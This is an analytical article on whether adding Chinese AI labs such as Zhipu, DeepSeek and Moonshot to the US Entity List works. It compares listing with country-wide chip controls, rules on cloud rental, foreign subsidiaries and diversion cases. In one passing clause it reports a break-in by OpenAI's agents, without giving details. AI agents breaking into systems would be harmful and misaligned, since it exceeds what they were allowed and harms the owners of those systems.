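# Is putting Chinese AI labs on the US Entity List effective or symbolic? The debate among policy analysts

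## What the Entity List does and which Chinese AI labs it covers

The Entity List is a US government list of foreign companies, institutes and people. No one may send them goods, software or technology covered by US export rules without a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps and enforces the list. The government created it in 1997 to keep US products out of foreign weapons programmes. Later administrations used it much more widely, most famously against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2019. In January 2025 BIS added Zhipu (also called Z.ai), a Beijing developer of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. US officials have since considered adding two better-known Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

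Policy analysts disagree about what listing an AI lab achieves. Labs buy few US goods directly. They mostly want compute from the United States, meaning the computing power needed to train and run AI models, and nearly all of it comes from specialised chips. The US company Nvidia designs the most sought-after of these chips, and separate rules already restrict their sale to every buyer in China, listed or not. Analysts can therefore call a lab's listing a gesture or argue that it closes gaps the other rules leave open. The debate involves researchers at US policy institutes such as the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), RAND, the Council on Foreign Relations and the Carnegie Endowment, though much of their work deals with chip controls in general rather than the listing of labs.

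### How a listing works

The End-User Review Committee decides which firms to list. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes the departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. BIS set out the legal test in the Federal Register (2025) when it listed Zhipu. There must be "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a firm has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee adds an entry by majority vote but removes or amends one only by unanimous vote, so a single department can block a removal that all the others support.

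BIS can add entities to the list or remove them on foreign policy grounds alone. In the same notice that listed Zhipu, it removed three Indian nuclear bodies, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, citing the value of closer energy cooperation with India.

The committee's vote has no legal effect until BIS issues a final rule adding the entry. BIS does this without advance notice or public comment because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from the usual procedure. Zhipu's listing took effect on the day it was published, 16 January 2025, with about a month's grace for goods already in transit. The most recent additions, in November 2026, took effect when the rule went on public inspection, two days before formal publication, according to IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026).

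Once a firm is listed, anyone who wants to send it an item subject to US export rules must first apply to BIS for a licence. These items include US-made goods, software and technology anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made products that depend on US technology. The requirement applies whether the listed firm is the buyer, go-between, recipient or final user, and it covers re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a single country. BIS also withdraws most licence exceptions, which let exporters ship certain items without applying.

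BIS can limit a listing to particular products, but Zhipu's licence requirement covers all items subject to US export rules, including ordinary office software from a US vendor as well as AI chips. BIS also announced in advance that it would review applications with "a presumption of denial", which means it will refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades it otherwise.

The main legal duty falls on the sender. A US company that ships to a listed firm without a licence breaks the law, and so does a distributor in a third country that re-exports US goods to it. Being on the list is not an offence, but US export rules also apply to anyone who causes, solicits or knowingly assists a violation. A listed lab that obtains US goods through a front company can therefore be liable, and so can the front company. The 2018 act sets criminal penalties of up to twenty years in prison and a million dollars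 per violation, and BIS can impose civil fines without a criminal trial.

Those penalties deter a company with American customers, staff or bank accounts far more than a firm that keeps all its business in China. Other governments do not enforce the controls for the United States. "We do not enforce America's export controls," Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said after the November 2026 listings, IANS reported. He added, however, that Singapore facilitates American checks and does not want companies to use the country to get round the restrictions.

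### What a listing leaves alone

A listing governs what people send to a firm. It does not freeze the firm's money or property, which the Treasury Department does through a separate sanctions list. Americans may also still use the firm's products. An American programmer may download and run one of Zhipu's models, for example, because the software is moving from China to the United States. A listed lab can still read American research papers and use most of the software that American developers have published openly, since published material largely falls outside US export rules.

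A listing also does not by itself forbid cloud rental, which means paying to use chips in someone else's data centre over the internet. But a new rule from November 2026 restricts large-scale rental to Chinese companies on other grounds.

The Entity List is also separate from the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which mainly restricts whom the Defense Department may buy from and had grown again by June 2026 (Shi, 2026, *How will the Pentagon's expanded blacklist of Chinese firms*).

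### The chip controls that bind every Chinese buyer

The rules that matter most to an AI lab apply to every buyer in China, whether or not it is on the Entity List. On 7 October 2022 BIS began to require a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. The requirement depended on the product and the destination, so it covered universities, search companies and military institutes alike.

The first version covered chips that met two thresholds. One was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The other was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which kept the processing performance of its leading chips but fell outside the rule because their connections were slower.

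In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed test, so processing performance alone was enough to bring a chip under control. It also added a measure of performance per unit of chip area to catch smaller chips that a buyer could combine. The A800 and H800 now required a licence. The revised rule also required a licence for exports to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even when the shipment was going to another country.

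An American supplier needs a licence to sell a server full of Nvidia H100 chips in Beijing, whether the customer is Zhipu, which is on the Entity List, or DeepSeek, which is not. To sell everyday business software, the supplier needs a licence for Zhipu but normally not for DeepSeek. The software restriction is therefore part of what the listing adds to other rules. The listing may also make a difference for chips, because it subjects Zhipu's licence applications to a standing presumption of denial, whereas Washington can soften its policy toward unlisted Chinese buyers whenever it chooses.

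BIS extended the country-wide approach again in November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule took effect on 19 November and has two main parts for AI labs. The first requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk that chips sent there will end up with Chinese users. Qualifying US-headquartered customers are excluded. The second requires a licence for chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to prevent remote computing in third countries from becoming a way round the existing restrictions.

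This rule also depends on where a company has its headquarters, not on whether it is on the Entity List. People familiar with the companies expect it to delay both Zhipu, which is on the list, and Moonshot, which is not, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

### Which labs BIS has listed

Chinese AI companies were on the Entity List years before the current debate about language models. In October 2019 BIS listed SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, among others, over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. SenseTime and iFlytek later built large language models.

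Zhipu was the first company added to the list chiefly for its work on advanced AI models. In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS listed ten Zhipu companies in Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Nanjing and Shenzhen. Its one-sentence explanation in the Federal Register was that they advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". BIS named no military customer, weapons project or illegal shipment. It was more specific about the one other Chinese company in the notice, which it accused of co-developing lithography technology (the printing of circuits onto silicon) for China's advanced chip factories. The US government may have had evidence against Zhipu that it did not publish, but its public case concerns the kind of research the company does rather than how it obtained its chips.

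In March 2025, the Trump administration added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit institute that had trained some of China's earliest very large models, and six subsidiaries of Inspur, a leading Chinese server maker. Inspur's parent company had been on the list since 2023, but BIS had to list the subsidiaries separately because a listing does not automatically cover companies owned by the entities it names. BIS issued a rule in September 2025 to extend listings to majority-owned affiliates, then suspended it that November.

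The interagency committee approved DeepSeek for listing in 2025, but BIS did not publish the entry. Reuters revealed this in June 2026, in a story Malay Mail ran as *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*. More than 100 other companies were in the same position, including the memory-chip maker CXMT, which the Pentagon had already put on its own list. One source counted at least 75 Chinese entities in advanced chipmaking, chipmaking equipment and AI modelling that had gone through the committee.

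The allegations against DeepSeek are more concrete than anything BIS published about Zhipu. A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to obtain advanced US chips illegally. The sources attributed the delay in listing DeepSeek to diplomacy. Since late 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for BIS, had sought to avoid listing Chinese parties because he feared raising tensions with Beijing, which dominates the supply of rare earth minerals that American manufacturers need. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay, but said it uses "many policy and enforcement tools", including the list.

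The sources were anonymous, but it is easy to check that BIS had added no one to the list since October 2025. Philip Luck, who studies supply chains at CSIS, counted this as the longest gap in more than a decade. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, took it as proof that trade policy was "overshadowing" a national security tool. The delay shows that Washington expected Beijing to object. It is weaker evidence that listing would have hurt DeepSeek, because governments also object to symbolic measures.

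A month later, Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from a model made by the US company Anthropic (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another.

On 23 November 2026, BIS added seven companies in Southeast Asia to the list, but neither lab. Most of the seven were connected with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm that rents out Nvidia chips. The seven included Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that develops the Qwen models. BIS cited a significant risk that the companies were or could become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users. Alibaba called the listing a mistake, saying Apex had "never diverted" restricted chips, and promised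 to fight it (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). Even if Apex never diverted chips, the legal test allows BIS to act on a risk of future diversion.

As of early December 2026, Zhipu and the Beijing Academy are on the Entity List, and DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to be off it. The entry for Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary, does not cover Alibaba itself. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, writes that this may be the first time Washington has used the list against an Alibaba unit. DeepSeek or Moonshot would not be the first Chinese model developer to be listed, because Zhipu has been on the list for almost two years.

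### What analysts dispute

One of the main questions in the debate over these listings is what they add for a lab that already could not freely buy advanced US chips. Part of the answer may be their effect on suppliers. One person who spoke to Reuters argued that listing matters most for obscure companies, whose business a US seller may not know. By that reasoning, a listing would matter less for DeepSeek, whose business sellers already know.

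Can a listed lab get round the restriction by renting compute abroad or buying through an intermediary, such as a reseller, a shell company or an affiliate that BIS has not named? And should Washington target named firms at all, or control computing power itself, whoever is using it? Luck told Reuters that the Entity List "is like whack-a-mole". Luck meant this as a reason to keep adding firms, and thought the pause in listings was probably letting US technology reach adversaries. The same comparison could also be used to argue for a different approach.

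## What a listing changes for a lab that buys few US goods

Zhipu wrote on WeChat, the day the Commerce Department announced its listing, that the decision "lacked factual basis" and would "not have a substantial impact" on its business (TechCentral, 2025). *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big* (Zhang, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that it already had all the core technology it needed to develop AI models.

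Companies tend to play down sanctions, but the case for calling this one symbolic does not depend on Zhipu's word. Before the listing, the chip controls of 2022 and 2023 already prevented every lab in China, including Zhipu, from freely buying Nvidia's best products. A model developer needs little else from American sellers. Besides compute and hardware, Zhipu mainly pays suppliers for data cleaning, model evaluation and marketing. Much of the software that AI researchers use is free to download, and the listing did not stop Zhipu from downloading it or renting cloud computing.

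The company went further before it sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. It told prospective investors that it had not relied on any items subject to US export rules between the start of 2022 and the middle of 2025, so the listing had done it no material harm. Its directors expected no such harm in the near future unless Washington widened the rules or listed more firms.

That claim is surprising because Zhipu trained large models in years when most developers used Nvidia chips. One possible explanation is that Zhipu rented much of its compute and the data centre operator bought the chips. If so, Zhipu is exposed to US rules mainly through its suppliers, and listing Zhipu alone would leave most of that exposure unaffected.

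### What a listing can add

Supporters of listing can point out that it covers more products than the chip controls do. Nvidia could design the A800 and H800 to fall below the thresholds in those controls, but Zhipu's listing has no threshold, so even an old graphics card or a network switch needs a licence if US export rules cover it.

BIS's Federal Register entries for Zhipu do not carry a "footnote 4" designation, which would have extended the licence requirement to more foreign-made goods that depend on US technology. Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, a newsletter article, says that Zhipu did receive this designation.

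A listing also makes some violations easier to prove. To show that a seller broke the chip rules, investigators have to establish what a chip can do and where it was going. If the recipient is on the Entity List, its name provides much of the proof. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, a short analysis for CSIS, call the list one of the most powerful tools in US export enforcement. They report that six of the year's seven enforcement actions through late June came from Entity List violations. Their count covers listed companies of every kind, so it is good evidence that enforcers find the list useful but weaker evidence that listing an AI lab leads to cases. The count also omits sales that suppliers decided not to attempt.

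Those abandoned sales may matter more than the prosecutions. Banks, suppliers and research partners often avoid a listed company even when the law allows the deal, because checking each transaction is expensive and a mistake can be ruinous. After BIS listed Huawei in 2019, some American companies held back from technical standards meetings that Huawei attended because they were unsure whether talking to its engineers counted as exporting technology. BIS issued a rule in June 2020 to clarify when they could take part.

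### Five purchases compared

A listing adds only the restrictions that other rules did not already impose. This effect can be roughly measured by comparing what two labs headquartered in Beijing may buy, one listed on Zhipu's terms and one unlisted. For some chips, the result of this comparison has changed several times.

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China so that it would fall below the October 2023 limits. In 2024 an unlisted Chinese lab could buy it without a licence, but a lab listed on Zhipu's terms needed one. Zhipu was listed in January 2025, so it needed a licence for H20s about three months before DeepSeek, which was unlisted. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for all Chinese buyers of the H20, and that summer it agreed to license sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

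On 13 January 2026 BIS moved the H200, a much stronger chip, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for Chinese buyers. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the conditions. Shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users. The chips must pass through a US testing laboratory, which lets the government collect a 25 percent tariff. Exporters must also identify the final users, which in theory should screen out blacklisted companies. Zhipu would still face a presumption of denial under its own Entity List entry.

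| What the lab wants | Unlisted lab | Listed lab | What the listing adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chip closed to all of China, such as Nvidia's Blackwell models | Needs a licence; BIS presumes denial | The same | Almost nothing |
| An H20 in 2024 | No licence needed | Needs a licence; BIS presumes denial | The whole restriction |
| An H200 under the January 2026 policy | Needs a licence; BIS decides case by case | Needs a licence; BIS presumes denial | Potentially a great deal, but little since Nvidia stopped shipping in November 2026 |
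| Rented chips abroad | May rent, but since November 2026 sellers may need a licence to supply data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | The same | Little in law, though a provider may turn away a listed customer |
| Ordinary US business software | Normally no licence needed | Needs a licence; BIS presumes denial | The whole restriction, though the lab can often find a substitute |

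A listing therefore adds most when Washington relaxes the controls on other Chinese companies. Zhipu's listing made no difference to its access to the H200 while no Chinese company could buy one. Once other companies had some chance of approval, the listing became an obstacle to buying a chip that, by an estimate Tang and Tran give, is about six times as powerful as the H20. They also cite an estimate that the new policy would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026.

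Deliveries of those chips were still negligible in July, even though the United States had licensed a wider group of buyers (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, received their first H200s in August. US licenses allowed each company up to about 100,000, most of which had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Beijing was also limiting purchases. Tang and Tran describe reports that it approved some imports only if the buyer also bought a minimum share of Chinese chips.

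Sales then rose sharply, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that Nvidia was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). For a few months, an unlisted lab with approval from both governments had a realistic chance of buying chips that Zhipu almost certainly could not. That advantage is gone for now, although Zhipu's legal position has not changed.

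This gives supporters of listing an argument that does not depend on its immediate effect. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*) that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Loosening the terms of Zhipu's entry, by contrast, would take a unanimous committee vote. BIS can still grant a licence despite a presumption of denial, but the listing makes it harder for a general relaxation of export controls to apply to Zhipu automatically.

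### Zhipu since its listing

Zhipu has grown quickly while on the list. Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), published under the company's new name, gives revenue of 954 million yuan (about $142 million), almost five times its revenue in the same period of 2025. Over about eleven months, the company released six versions of its GLM models, from GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.3. Scores for these versions on an intelligence index from the testing company Artificial Analysis rose from 32 to 60.

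Zhipu also attracted investors, raising about HK$4.35 billion (roughly $555 million) in its January 2026 share sale, with Linklaters (2026), a large international law firm, as its Hong Kong and US counsel. By September it had completed another multibillion-dollar sale, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). Its revenue from installing models on customers' own systems in Southeast Asia grew from about 1 million yuan in all of 2024 to about 18 million in the first half of 2025. Some partners may have quietly declined to work with Zhipu, and investors might have paid more for a company not on the Entity List, but it is hard to argue that the listing cut Zhipu off from foreign money and customers.

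Compute has been a more serious problem. Demand for Zhipu's services had exceeded its computing power since February 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026). The company raised prices for access to its models by 83 percent in the first quarter, Mo and Chen reported for Reuters. Zhipu attributed the increase to surging demand, and its interim results describe the shortage of compute as global. The timing supports that account, since the shortage began more than a year after the listing.

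Zhipu has turned to Chinese chips to meet demand. It reports a cluster of more than 100,000 of them for inference, or running finished models for users. Its engineers had to work around the chips' limited memory capacity and bandwidth, which made very long inputs especially hard to support. They wrote a dedicated inference engine that tripled performance on the same hardware, and the company now says the chips are about as cost-effective as mainstream imported ones for coding work. These are the company's own figures, and they cover only inference. A lab can train a model on American chips and run it on Chinese ones, so the cluster does not show that Zhipu can train models without Nvidia.

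The shortage of American chips burdened Zhipu with the engineering work, but it is hard to tell how much of that burden came from the listing. DeepSeek, which is not listed, also moved toward Chinese chips. Sharma notes that in August 2025 it released a model in a data format meant for the next generation of Chinese chips, and that eight Chinese chipmakers ran a later DeepSeek model on their hardware the day it was released. The country-wide controls and Beijing's support for domestic chips could explain both companies' choices. The listing is most likely to have kept chips from Zhipu in the second half of 2026, when H200s were reaching other Chinese companies.

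Comparing Zhipu's progress with DeepSeek's and Moonshot's would not show conclusively what a listing changes, because neither is an ordinary unlisted company. The interagency committee approved DeepSeek's listing in 2025, and suppliers have known since June 2026 that the listing could appear at any time. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. BIS has been investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese firms obtained advanced US chips illegally, according to a July 2026 Reuters story carried by CTV News.

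Suspicion can affect a company's supplies long before a listing does. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, the Singapore chip-rental firm that BIS listed in November 2026. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list the following month, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). If suppliers already treat DeepSeek or Moonshot with similar caution, comparing them with Zhipu would understate the effect of listing. The labs also differ in funding, customers and existing stocks of chips. Comparing Zhipu before and after January 2025 is also flawed because new chip rules came out the same week it was listed.

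### Listing as punishment

In July 2026 the Trump administration began to discuss the Entity List as a penalty for distillation. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than its American rivals. After officials accused Moonshot of copying from Anthropic's Fable model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that the administration accepted small-scale or authorised distillation as a normal way to make cheaper models, but treated large-scale copying through fraudulent accounts as theft.

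Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) calls the accusation technically weak and quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought the timing meant that Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher". The article recommends that companies take complaints about stolen intellectual property to the International Trade Commission, a US agency that can block infringing imports.

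Some officials wanted to restrict American use of Chinese models, and the article's other objection is that it is puzzling to do this with "export controls on imports". A listing does not stop Americans from using a lab's models, although Axios described a listing of Chinese labs as a step that would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license". In July 2026 the American AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model from the listed company Zhipu, to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Zhipu says that a later model, GLM-5.3-Flash, topped the rankings on OpenRouter, an American marketplace for AI models, on its first day there.

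A listing might still discourage American customers, even though it does not bind them. According to the Reuters story, Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, wrote that the administration could "create large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI competes with those models. Zhipu's popularity on OpenRouter suggests that listing alone does not create enough risk to deter users.

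The threat of listing can influence a lab only if the lab has something to lose. An unlisted lab that hopes to buy H200s has much more to lose when Nvidia is shipping them than when it is not. Once the lab is listed, Washington loses the leverage the threat gave it, unless it can credibly offer to remove the lab from the list in return for better behaviour. That offer is hard to guarantee because removal requires a unanimous vote.

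Other proposals combine listing with other measures. Sun (2026) discusses two in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. Joe Khawam has outlined sanctions on Chinese distillation that would escalate in phases. Ryan Fedasiuk has catalogued security threats from China's open-source models and proposed regulatory tools to limit their spread. Sun groups their proposed measures as Entity List designations, financial sanctions and criminal prosecutions, and argues that all of them restrict supply but do not change the Chinese incentives that create the demand.

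According to Sun, tighter controls even strengthen those incentives. When a lab can buy fewer foreign chips, it relies more on Chinese ones, which local governments subsidise. One Beijing development zone refunds 40 percent of a company's computing costs if it uses Chinese chips and 30 percent if it does not. As the lab adapts its software and staff to the subsidised chips, switching away becomes expensive, and the lab has more reason to follow the state's priorities. It then looks for technical gains wherever it can, including through distillation, which prompts calls in Washington for still tighter controls.

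Sun accepts that enforcement raises the cost of smuggling and deters some offenders. The cycle would also break down if Chinese chips were too weak to train competitive models, though Sun thinks they are not that weak. His argument is about export controls in general, and it applies to some lab listings more than others. If a listing takes away few chips, as sceptics say, it cannot push the lab much further toward Chinese suppliers. The cycle would matter most in the H200 case, where a listed lab has to rely on Chinese chips while its unlisted rivals can buy American ones.

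### Costs to cooperation on AI safety

In May 2024 Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that leading developers made at a summit in Seoul. The US added it to the Entity List eight months later. *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025), a report from the regulatory news service MLex, predicted that the listing would damage international cooperation and business confidence. After the US listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, The Wire China reported that joint work on AI risks would become harder. The academy had hosted a conference the year before where the heads of Zhipu, Moonshot and other Chinese labs shared a stage.

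A listing still allows Americans to meet a lab's researchers and discuss published work with them. But they may need a licence to share unpublished technology, and some safety research depends on sharing it. A university's lawyers may prefer to avoid contact altogether rather than work out whether a licence is needed, as some companies did with Huawei.

A listing also carries a diplomatic risk. When Bessent made his threat, the US and Chinese governments were preparing an AI dialogue for September 2026. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Reuters that Chinese retaliation could "scuttle" both the dialogue and a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi planned for 24 September. He thought the outcome would depend on how many companies Washington targeted and how severely. The presidents met that month, and the United States announced a bilateral AI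 dialogue afterwards. Washington had not listed Moonshot or DeepSeek by then, so Triolo's warning remains untested.

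## How Chinese labs still reach US chips

Chinese AI developers that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips at home still use them. Some rent chips in foreign data centres, and others buy them through overseas subsidiaries or intermediaries. Smugglers also bring chips into China. Listing a lab can block a transaction only if the lab is a party to it, and in the biggest known cases another company bought the chips.

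### Renting chips abroad

US export rules cover the movement of goods, software and technology. When a lab in Beijing rents chips in Indonesia, it sends data and instructions over the internet and gets results back, but the chips stay in Indonesia. BIS concluded in January 2009 that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity this way, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre could therefore rent chips to a Chinese customer that could not legally buy them.

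The same reasoning applied to companies on the Entity List. A listing restricts what people may send to a firm, but a rented chip stays in the data centre. Zhipu, which is listed, could therefore rent chips on much the same legal terms as DeepSeek, provided the data centre did not also give it controlled software or technology.

BIS narrowed this freedom slightly in May 2025. It warned that suppliers might need a licence to send advanced chips to a cloud provider if they knew the provider would use them to train AI models for a Chinese company, and knew the models were meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It also warned Americans not to support such training. Ordinary commercial training was unaffected. A listing could have mattered indirectly. BIS had publicly accused Zhipu of advancing China's military modernisation, so a supplier that knew Zhipu was the customer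 would have found it harder to claim it didn't know about a military purpose. But military modernisation is a much broader charge than military intelligence work.

Several large Chinese companies rented chips under these rules. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the main cases:

- INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science.
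- Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for the use of 15,000 B200s, which are Blackwell chips.
- Alibaba and ByteDance used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their latest language models. Tan gives no figure for either company.

These rentals are better documented than most claims about smuggling, because press investigations and commercial contracts describe them. The legality of some may be less certain than Tan suggested in May 2026 by calling such rentals "perfectly legal". In its November 2026 rule on remote access, BIS made assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments that Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable".

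Tan also reports the counterargument that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adjust an existing frontier model (fine-tuning) but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That is fair by the standard of the largest American projects, but DeepSeek said it trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, each with less than half the processing performance of a Blackwell chip. A cluster the size of INF Tech's could therefore have trained a model that was competitive just a year earlier.

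### The November 2026 rule on rental

Suppliers now need a licence to equip data centres that provide Chinese companies, listed or not, with "significant" compute. BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of processing performance, the measure used in its earlier chip controls. A B200 chip is rated at about 36,000 units, so the threshold equals roughly 330 chips. INF Tech's rental would be about seven times the threshold, and Tencent's about 45 times.

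BIS's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), gives data centres that already serve customers it covers 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will judge applications case by case rather than presume denial. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, so Alibaba and ByteDance can keep renting chips to suggest products and videos.

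Moonshot's reaction is early evidence that the rule has an effect. Within days of the rule's announcement, the company dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, as The Information first reported in *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would not by itself have made that rental illegal. In the first week of November, the company was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips to rent in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Nvidia also told server suppliers to halt shipments while it adapted to the new requirements, according to *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments* (Thailand Business News, 2026).

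Chinese labs can still rent some chips by staying below the threshold. BIS adds together the compute of linked data centres, but Tan warns that customers can spread training across several sites or hide behind shell companies. The November rule covers overseas data centres and appears to leave out those inside the United States. When an American company buys chips for use at home, no export takes place, so BIS has little power over whom it rents them to. Tan thought Chinese companies were probably using American data centres too, but found much less information about this.

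The Entity List does affect the rental of H200 chips sold under the January 2026 policy, which allowed some sales to China. Buyers must screen remote users to keep out prohibited parties, which BIS (2026) defined by reference to the part of its regulations that contains the Entity List. Applicants must also name any remote users headquartered in China. A Chinese cloud company with licensed H200s could therefore disclose DeepSeek as a customer and hope for approval, but it would probably have to turn Zhipu away. Nvidia has stopped shipping these chips, so the rules now matter mainly for those it has already delivered.

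### Subsidiaries outside China

The 2023 chip controls also covered sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but in 2025 it became unclear whether BIS was still enforcing that provision.

In January 2025 the Biden administration moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. That May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. These changes caused confusion because exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement still applied.

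BIS answered a year later, on 31 May 2026. Its one-page *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) said the requirement still applied because it was older than the Diffusion Rule. Tolomia (2026) reported in Quartz that a BIS spokesperson described the guidance as a clarification of requirements "in place since 2023". Trump officials disputed that there had ever been a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). They may be right about the law, but a requirement does not stop many sales if sellers believe it has lapsed.

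Nobody has published a reliable count of those sales. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that Nvidia's best chips may have been reaching Chinese subsidiaries for almost a year, in unknown numbers. Tom's Hardware (2026) relayed a claim that the total was in the hundreds of thousands, and suggested that these sales could help explain a 366 percent rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. The rise is weak evidence on its own, because American cloud companies were also building data centres there.

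BIS said that genuine data centre operators could continue to use, store and service their chips "until further notice", and it did not try to recover chips that had already been sold. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026), this permission covers data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence.

Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, warned that Chinese subsidiaries abroad could also buy advanced AI chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to its customers' designs. TSMC has to make extra checks on such orders, but McGuire did not think they closed the gap. BIS's November 2026 rule addresses at least part of it. Manufacturers must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips, and the rule gives them fewer ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or its parent company is based.

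Listing a parent company would have done little to stop these purchases, because the listing would not have covered its unlisted subsidiaries. If Zhipu had bought chips through an unlisted subsidiary in Singapore during the year of uncertainty, its listing would not have applied unless a listed company was also a party to the deal, for example as the final user.

### Megaspeed and the Moonshot allegation

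A lab can also use chips that an unrelated company has bought. Megaspeed, the chip-rental firm that BIS listed in November 2026, has Chinese customers, and US officials suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes trade records, obtained by Bloomberg, which show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, worth about $787 million, into Malaysia in November 2025, five months after Nvidia put it on the "no-sell" list. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had undercounted Megaspeed's purchases through hardware partners by 50,000 chips in the figures it gave US officials.

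The records are good evidence that the chips reached Malaysia, but they do not prove that any went on to China. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal inquiry, according to a joint statement quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Singapore has separately investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped through the country to Malaysia.

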